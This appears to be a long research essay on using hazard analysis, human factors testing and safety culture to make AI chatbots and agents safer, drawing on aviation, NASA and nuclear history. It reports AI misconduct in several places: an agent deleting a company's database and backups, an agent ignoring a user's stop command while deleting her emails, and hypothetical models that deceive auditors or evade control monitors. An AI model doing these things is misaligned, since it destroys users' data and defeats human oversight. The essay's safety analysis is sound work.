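For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees thought both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA) would bring useful structure to their work. They were more familiar with FMEA, but thought it gave them no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. They thought STPA was better at this, but wanted concrete evidence that it worked. One product manager said companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions, since the interviewees weren't safety engineers and had only about a five-minute introduction to each method.

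In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a product that generates images from text. They looked at the preparation of training data, the way the product combined several models, and its use by a filmmaker. Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, not counting workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers. In total, they identified 47 possible failures with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA.

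The lists overlapped. With both methods, the researchers found that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. With STPA, they also found problems between teams. One team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for another to use them, and the product team received no feedback from the filter that checked the finished images. These findings support using STPA, but the same person led both sets of analyses, so the comparison wasn't independent. The researchers also didn't analyse the inside of the image model, which is hard to divide into parts or control loops.

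In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a sepsis alert for premature babies, software that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators. They found that the basic steps worked for all three. The sepsis model's accuracy could pass an audit, yet a clinician who misread an alert or trusted it too much could still make a wrong diagnosis. They also had to add a cause that analysts don't usually consider in STPA, which is that retraining or new uses can change a model's behavior faster than anyone updates the safeguards. They acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback poorly describes people making a decision together.

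In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied a hypothetical company that does its own research with an AI model it doesn't fully trust. Other models monitor the model's work, a human auditor checks suspicious cases, and a team can shut the model down. Mylius traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes. In one scenario, the team detects an attempt to send out confidential data but delays the shutdown because an important project would suffer and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the model persuades the auditor to approve harmful work.

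Testing the model alone would never reveal that the security staff lack authority. However, Mylius analysed a published scenario, not a real company, and the report shows only 4 of the 18 hazards on its list. The existing safety argument for that scenario was also only a sketch, so finding gaps in it doesn't show that another careful method would have missed them.

### Does the result depend on the analyst's imagination?

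Kroll and colleagues name limited imagination as one reason organisations underestimate risk, and STPA doesn't remove it. If the analysts leave the pharmacist out of the medication diagram, nobody will examine what the pharmacist might do wrong. The four types of error help because they prompt analysts to consider possibilities they might otherwise skip. Rismani and colleagues also suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

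Language models can help people identify more hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of these hazards, such as recommending trails during dangerous conditions. When they examined their proposed safeguards, they also noticed that they had designed a monitoring dashboard without making sure anyone would look at it.

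Today's models would probably produce better lists, but someone still has to decide which hazards matter. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of their 50 hazards. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models can suggest new failures for an FMEA but score them inconsistently, so people need to check the results. The tools also create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found that such a tool might email a report that still contained unresolved errors. An analyst who accepts a long, fluent list without checking it may be showing automation complacency.

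### Can analysts set bounds on a general-purpose model?

The medication assistant has a single purpose, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Several practitioners in the 2022 interviews doubted that either method would work for a system with no defined use. One answer is to analyse a particular use instead of the model. For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues limited their analysis to creating and publishing a storyboard, because a person doing this can still change the prompt, apply a filter or decide not to publish.

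Another answer is to build narrower products. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose agents are too broad for precise safety requirements. They analysed an agent that only resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books a private medical appointment, and the agent moves a meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. Using steps adapted from STPA, the researchers derived a requirement to keep private details out of such emails unless the user agrees. They turned it into a rule that separate software enforces, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. An automated checker found leaks without the rules and none with them, but it checked a formal model of the system, not a working product.

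These answers work well for a hospital or company that chooses how to use a model, but they help less with uses that no organisation has chosen. If a doctor uses her phone to ask a general chatbot about a dose, none of the requirements for the medication assistant apply. The model's developer can still analyse what it controls in every use, such as how it releases updates and who can shut the model down.

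### Is there proof that STPA prevents accidents?

There is very little evidence on how well hazard analysis methods such as FMEA and STPA work on AI in practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that it was unclear whether anyone had used either method this way, and the later studies are mostly demonstrations by researchers. The most encouraging result comes from a trial of STPA at Google that Mylius describes. Two engineers working part-time for only five months found defects in Google's services, and Google's account concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the trial concerned the reliability of online services, not AI, and the conclusion about incidents relies on hindsight. Thomas, who co-wrote Google's account, also co-wrote the STPA manual.

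Accidents are often too rare to prove directly that STPA prevents them, and its supporters can point out that crew training in aviation has the same problem. But STPA lacks the indirect evidence that crew training has, since none of these AI studies shows that a company built a safer product by using it.

In a fairer test, researchers could give several teams the design of an AI system as it stood at launch, without telling them what happened later. One team would use STPA, and the others would use FMEA or ordinary brainstorming for the same number of hours. The researchers could then count how many of the system's real incidents each team predicted, and how many of the team's other warnings were worth acting on.

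## Do these methods work for chatbots and AI agents?

Unlike an infusion pump, a chatbot doesn't have known users, a short list of tasks or a design that stays the same after testing. People use the same chatbot for help with homework, tax returns and chest pain, so its developer can't recruit 15 participants from every group of users or list every critical task. The developer may also replace the model several times a year, and an update can change how it responds to people. One update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), Cummings called for routine tests with people after every meaningful software change, but added that researchers still had to work out which changes are meaningful.

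A chatbot's wrong answers also tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. An AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as running commands or sending emails, may work for a long time while its user does something else. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four agent sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to.

As with hazard analysis, developers can still use human factors methods if they analyze one task at a time, such as approving an agent's action, judging an answer or taking over a half-finished job.

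### Why approval becomes automatic

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, did so by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent Codex. Under manual approval, 720 would have interrupted the user. A second AI model reviewed those 720 and rejected 7. A user who agreed with it would have clicked "allow" about 100 times for every refusal, a task much like Mackworth's, in which people watched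 a pointer for a rare double jump.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

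Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to replace most approval requests with automated review. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.

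Yan's participants had an easier job because they made only 18 decisions, read plain-language descriptions, and had good reason to refuse more than a third of the requests. Some of the actions they let through were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. People can apparently review an agent's actions reasonably well when requests are few, clear and often worth refusing.

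The most common kind of approval request shows a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks among the least informative designs. Approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that paper analysed, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

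People automate approval of an agent's actions more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but these rates don't measure whether users interrupt at the right moments.

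Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. It found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and this remained true after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample wasn't representative, but the results give little reason to expect that training on the dangers would solve the problem.

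### Fewer and better decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because the user can compare it with what she wanted. Reviewing plans also addresses the most common reasons for stepping in. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

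An agent can still go wrong after the user approves its plan, so the developer has to decide when the agent should check in with the user again. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a question of saving time. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps, each with a 2% chance of error, and the user has to redo everything since the last check if she finds an error. If she checks only at the end, she has a 45% chance of having to redo all 30 steps, so the expected loss is about 14 steps. If she checks after every ten steps, the expected loss is between five and six. The two extra checks are worthwhile if together they take less time than about eight steps.

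Zhou and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to time checks in a study with 48 people. The timed checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The calculation also implies that more reliable agents need fewer checks. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the expected loss from a single final check is less than one step. But the calculation assumes that the user can redo the work, and some mistakes are permanent.

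*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an incident in which a coding agent, working on a routine task for the company PocketOS, used an access key meant for managing web domains. The key also allowed the agent to delete live data, and it deleted the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds. An approval request might have prevented this, but a key with narrower permissions, or a backup the key couldn't access, would have been a better defence because neither depends on someone paying attention.

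Permanent actions are rare enough for people to review them carefully. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, though a model made the estimate with incomplete information about what customers' systems did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that approval requests make clear whether the user can undo the action. It also warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

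Letting users set their own rules in advance could reduce requests, but in Yan's experiment it made them more likely to approve out-of-scope actions when asked. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

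### Relying on a chatbot's answer

People can't judge an answer's accuracy well from how it reads. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

AI systems can help people make fewer mistakes by expressing doubt. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's unclear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

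The benefit depends on the model expressing doubt about the answers it gets wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong, and expresses doubt about 5 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. A user who double-checks those 14 answers will find half the errors. The other 5 errors are among the 86 answers that sound certain, and she may trust those more than before. If the chatbot expressed doubt about everything, she would probably learn to ignore it, as nurses learn to ignore false alarms.

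Sources help if people check them properly. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources. However, the physicians in Chanda's study often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

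General warnings seem to do little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. The researchers told them at the start that the automatic tests covered only basic functions and that code could pass and still be wrong, a warning much like the small print under a chatbot's answers. In 71 tasks, the agent's code passed the tests but contained a planted defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

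Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a warning may have to arrive with the answer it applies to. The traffic light that helped physicians catch errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations did this by rating each one separately.

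### Taking over from an agent

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 working agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs make handover easier, but runs are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that showing people a log of what an agent did is a poor way to bring them up to date. They watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the people and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Participants also found the log long and repetitive.

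The researchers then had 12 people review finished tasks with three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) also focuses on the choices an agent made without telling the user, such as filling a gap in the instructions, and on the evidence the user needs to check them. For the aquarium, it is probably more important to show what the agent assumed about the price of a two-year-old's ticket than which pages it opened.

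In a final study, another 12 people found errors faster with an interface based on these lessons, but they were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few participants, a moderate improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

How quickly a person can take over depends on the task, and nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how long it takes to take over from an agent that has worked for hours. Pilots need roughly 8 to 11 seconds to respond to an urgent alert they have to diagnose, and by then PocketOS's database would have been gone. An agent therefore has to stop before it takes a fast and permanent action.

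Slower work takes minutes to check. Each task in Dissanayake's study involved a single function, and participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If four agents each returned one such function every 45 minutes, checking all four at 10.8 minutes each would take about 43 of those minutes. In Wu's survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

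The person taking over also needs a stop control that works. In 42 of the 695 cases coded for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an attempt to stop, override or hand over failed to restore human control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. A stop button should cut off the agent's access to the user's accounts rather than send the model another message to interpret.

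### The last defence or a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Two of her examples were Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447.

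The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 fits her description well. Its designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the software struggled to identify a possible threat, and the system couldn't detect that she was distracted. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. At the National Academies workshop, where Elish asked a panel what "human in the loop" should mean, Cummings described another case in which people could watch self-driving cars but couldn't intervene to prevent a crash.

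Approval requests can work the same way. If a developer approves her sixtieth command of the afternoon and it deletes a customer's data, the record will show that she authorised it, but not that people in her position catch about one dangerous command in twenty.

The best argument for keeping the human check is that only the user knows what she meant. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised, an early version of Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as covered by the user's instructions. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, may or may not permit the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues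 warn against treating OpenAI's reviewer as a guarantee.

Both views can be right about different checks. A user who reviews three serious decisions a day, can see the consequences and has time to think provides real protection against mistakes, but one who clicks through hundreds of commands mostly serves to take the blame. A company that relies on its users to catch mistakes should have to show that typical users can do so.

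### What AI companies test and publish

AI companies study how people use their products. The aquarium study came mostly from researchers at Microsoft Research, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish data on approvals. But no company developing the most capable general-purpose models seems to have published a usability validation of a chatbot or agent comparable to one for a medical device. There also seems to be no public information about how many human factors specialists these companies employ, or whether those specialists can delay a release.

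Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers comes closest to a good device validation. Anthropic planted a rare and dangerous event without telling participants what it was measuring, and the results supported changing the design instead of lengthening the warning. But the experiment covered one task in an artificial setting, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention asking the testers why they approved the command, a step the FDA considers essential.

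The new design also gives users a different critical task, which is noticing when the automated reviewer has let a harmful command through, possibly long after the command ran. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a test of how well users do this.

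## What does a safety culture consist of?

A usability test makes a product safer only if someone acts on the result. If testers approve dangerous commands, the company can redesign the product or ship it anyway, and its choice depends largely on its safety culture. Culture is hard to observe because it includes people's beliefs. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) therefore distinguishes what an organisation *is* (its members' beliefs and values) from what it *has* (its practices and controls). Reason thinks practices are easier to change. Adults rarely adopt new attitudes because someone tells them to, but they may come to believe in what they do every day.

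Reason also argues that culture matters most in organisations with many layers of defence, because it affects every layer. A strong culture can still value the wrong thing. From the 1860s to the 1880s, the Royal Navy judged a ship's commander largely by how brightly the ship shone. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out.

### Practices an outsider could observe

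Researchers who study safe organisations often tell of a sailor on the American aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship's officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony, even though the mistake was his own and had led to an expensive delay.

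Leaders are more likely to accept a delay if they agreed to it in advance. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the "error budget" that many technology companies use to limit outages. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When a team has used up those minutes, it stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but companies deliberately make it difficult.

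Staff also need the authority to stop work themselves. Kroll and colleagues point out that a junior pilot's right to override a captain means little unless the airline has already decided to bear the short-term loss. The other practices to look for are reporting without fear, a questioning attitude, learning from mistakes, and clear responsibility for each decision.

Three well-known models describe most of these practices in different words. *The case for change*, a paper on aviation workers' wellbeing, lists the five parts of Reason's model as an informed, reporting, learning, just and flexible culture. In a flexible culture, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists nine traits in its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. The traits describe how people behave when safety conflicts with production, schedule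 or cost.

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorts organisations by how they handle information. In a *pathological* organisation, people hide it or use it as a weapon. In a *bureaucratic* one, it stays within departments and official channels. In a *generative* one, it reaches whoever needs it. Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts behaved like a generative organisation in 1999, after it found errors in 20 of 279 prostate biopsies. It hired consultants to check about 6,000 more and wrote 88,000 letters to patients explaining what had happened.

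| Practice | Reason's parts | NRC traits | Westrum's generative type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders accept delay | No separate part | Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders put the mission before their own status |
| Staff can stop work | Flexible | No separate trait | Staff have the power to act |
| Reporting without fear | Reporting, just | Environment for raising concerns; respectful work environment; effective safety communications | Bad news travels quickly |
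| Questioning attitude | Informed | Questioning attitude | Staff investigate signs of trouble |
| Learning | Learning | Continuous learning; problem identification and resolution | A fix in one place leads to checks elsewhere |
| Clear responsibility | Just | Personal accountability; work processes | Staff feel responsible for the whole mission |

The three models agree most closely on reporting and learning, and less on blame. Reason wants a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while Westrum considers seeking justice after a failure typical of bureaucracies and thinks a generative organisation looks for the fault in the system. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be, because all three draw on many of the same accidents.

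### Just culture and the broken work stand

Reason discusses an aircraft technician who has to inspect a fuselage for cracks at night. Company policy requires a work stand and bright lights, but the stand is broken and there are no such lights. The shift is short-staffed and the aircraft is about to leave. The technician walks underneath with a torch and misses a dangerous crack.

If he had used the stand and the lights and still missed the crack, almost nobody would want to punish him. If the equipment had been available and he had used a torch to save effort, he would have deserved some blame. The actual case is harder to judge because he broke the same rule, but was trying to get an inspection done at all. Reason concludes that the company was ultimately responsible. He cites a survey of the nuclear industry that traced about 60% of human performance problems to inadequate or unworkable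 procedures.

David Marx, a safety consultant whose work Reason draws on, would judge the technician by whether he knowingly took an unjustifiable risk, instead of by the rule he broke or the harm that followed. On this view, the technician would deserve the same treatment even if the fuselage had not been cracked. Just culture therefore differs from a blanket amnesty, which Reason rejects because workers usually know which colleagues are reckless and lose respect for managers who let them carry on.

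The technician could have told his supervisor about the stand and recorded that he had used a torch, but he believed he had to choose between a poor inspection and none. If he signed off the inspection as normal, he hid the problem from the people who could have delayed the flight. It would be fair to blame him for that if the airline thanked people who delayed flights, and much less fair if it punished them. An engineer at an AI company faces a similar choice when a safety test takes two weeks and the release is one week away. The engineer can run a shortened test and say so, which is very different from reporting the full test as complete.

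### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA had launched, and called what she found the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes this as a gradual process in which people redefine an anomaly as normal.

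The designers of the space shuttle's O-rings had not expected hot gas to reach the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin and a backup ring, and classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm the judgement. As Vaughan puts it, technical experts "defined risk away". Managers had mostly followed NASA's own rules for accepting risk, so replacing them with more honest people would not have solved the problem. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the lives of the Challenger crew.

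The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights had launched in both cool and warm weather. When a presidential commission later included the undamaged flights, it found O-ring damage on all four launches below 65°F, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

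Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The design rules did not allow foam to strike the shuttle, but foam had done so on many flights, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. Engineers who wanted images of the wing in orbit did not get them. As before the Challenger accident, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

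The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the Columbia accident resulted from the shuttle programme's history and management. It found that NASA had tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification, while the safety staff who should have objected stayed silent. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) had no confidence that other corrections would work unless NASA also changed its organisation, and it expected internal resistance.

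Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the chapter is not an independent test of her theory. The theory also benefits from hindsight. NASA accepted many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and an organisation that stopped work for every anomaly would never launch anything. A more useful warning sign than the acceptance of an anomaly is that people keep widening the acceptable range because nothing bad has happened yet, without learning why the anomaly occurs.

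### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no culture can prevent every accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a small example of an unforeseen interaction from Three Mile Island, where a maintenance tag covering an indicator light kept the operators from noticing a closed valve.

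Perrow thought that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control because there is no time for discussion. He doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that societies should abandon technologies such as nuclear power, whose accidents could be catastrophic.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to avoid accidents despite doing hazardous work. On aircraft carriers, they found that crews followed a strict hierarchy for routine work but deferred to people with relevant expertise when something went wrong, which is close to Reason's flexible culture. These high-reliability organisations train constantly and have people check one another's work. As Reason wrote in *Human error* (2000), they are also preoccupied with the possibility of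 failure. But the researchers had chosen organisations with good safety records, which can be partly due to luck.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like a hard case for Perrow, because the armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But Sagan found a long series of near misses, some of which safeguards had helped to cause. For example, the air force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. A nuclear explosion from one of its bombs could have been mistaken for an attack.

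Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. His evidence shows that extra safeguards can create new dangers and that military organisations often learned little from their near misses. But it can't settle whether a disaster was inevitable, because in each near miss something stopped the disaster. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, since a believer can always reply that the accident hasn't happened yet.

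Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that additional controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Removing the hazard is better still, as the United States did after the Thule crash when it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on routine alert.

AI developers can partly choose how tightly coupled their systems are. A chatbot whose user reads each answer before acting leaves time to catch a mistake, while the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds left too little. Narrower permissions would have loosened the coupling without requiring anyone to understand the model better.

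### Proposals for AI developers

In 2023, the researcher David Manheim argued that audits and standards turn into box-ticking at companies that don't care about safety. He also explained why AI developers would find it hard to build a safety culture. They disagree about what the risks are. Many of the harms they worry about are rare, lie in the future or would fall on other people, so developers don't see reminders of them in their daily work, as builders do on a building site. Checklists and drills mostly deal with known dangers. Manheim suggested giving staff regular work that makes future risks concrete, including risk analysis and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail).

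Hendrycks and colleagues propose more specific measures. Before training a model, a company would have to present evidence that its plans are safe, instead of waiting for someone else to prove them dangerous. This would reverse the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced. The company would also hire outside red teams, release models to a few users first, review research before publishing it and plan how to respond to emergencies.

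One story illustrates how a company can have a risk officer and a review process without giving either the power to delay a release. The chief risk officer warns that a new model could help hackers, but the other executives outvote the officer, and the release goes well enough. When the officer objects to the next model, the chief executive answers that the last one turned out fine. The officer resigns and, because of a non-disparagement agreement, says nothing in public.

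Kroll and colleagues warn against this kind of reform. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they argue that managers cannot install a culture like an operating system. For example, a company can appoint an official critic, but experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. This is compatible with Reason's advice to begin with practices, but a practice should change who can decide something, and the company should check whether the practice does so.

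Their second criticism is that AI safety research treats safety as a property of models. Researchers align models, test them on benchmarks and add filters, but a model that passes every test can still cause harm if managers ignore the results or users misunderstand the product. They also reject the framing of AI itself as a source of disaster, and object to the attention given to hypothetical future systems. The last complaint doesn't fit the published research very well. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a Tech Policy Press article by researchers who reviewed peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023, reports that very few dealt explicitly with extinction. But most of the other papers could still be about models, so the review doesn't refute the main criticism.

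A model's behaviour can itself be a hazard. Unlike a valve, a model might try to pass its inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ways in which an AI system might pursue a flawed goal to extremes or appear to be under control when it isn't. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article by Bhardwaj from October 2026, cites a case in which an AI hacked a government healthcare website in Australia after its developer lost control of it. To judge whether a human auditor can supervise a model, an analyst has to know whether the model can deceive the auditor, which only research on models can establish.

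The two kinds of work depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a model's reward while tidying their code. The model learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training. Understanding the bug required knowledge of the model, but preventing a repeat also required someone to watch the training or an automatic way to halt it.

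### Does the comparison with nuclear power hold?

Many proposals for AI safety borrow from nuclear power, which has engineering limits that AI lacks. American rules for emergency cooling, for example, require a plant's operators to show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if the reactor lost coolant. Nobody can give a comparable number for a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues add that reactors rest on well-understood theory, whereas AI developers can't fully explain how their models work.

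*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works commonly note that AI is software, advances faster and comes mostly from private companies, and that there is no shared view of its dangers. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts and shows which policies probably won't transfer. The works on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic. Some recommend that developers set risk thresholds in advance and show that they stay below them.

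Such thresholds can come from experience as well as from physics. Thiokol's engineers didn't know at what temperature an O-ring would fail, so they recommended launching at no lower a temperature than the coldest previous launch. An AI company can likewise refuse to give an agent more access than the company has tested it with. But the company can move a limit like this whenever it becomes inconvenient, as NASA did with O-ring damage. The limit works better if, before a release depends on it, the company writes down what it is, the reason for it and the evidence that would justify changing it.

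The pace of change in AI is a more serious difference. Nuclear operators can apply a lesson from one reactor to similar reactors for decades, while an AI company may replace its model within months. Lessons about how managers treat bad news should therefore last much longer than lessons about a particular model's faults. The nuclear and shuttle accidents mainly offer lessons about management.

AI companies also have different incentives from nuclear utilities. Bhardwaj calls AI companies hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness can push the others to follow, and cites the nuclear industry as one that learned to regulate itself. But many American nuclear utilities were local monopolies when they began to do so after Three Mile Island, so they could share safety information without losing customers to one another. AI companies compete directly, which gives them more reason to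 keep their problems secret.

The nuclear industry has also had a regulator, the NRC, with inspectors at its plants. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC has approved changes that reflect a cut of about 38% in resources for safety inspections.

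## What happened when AI developers saw warning signs?

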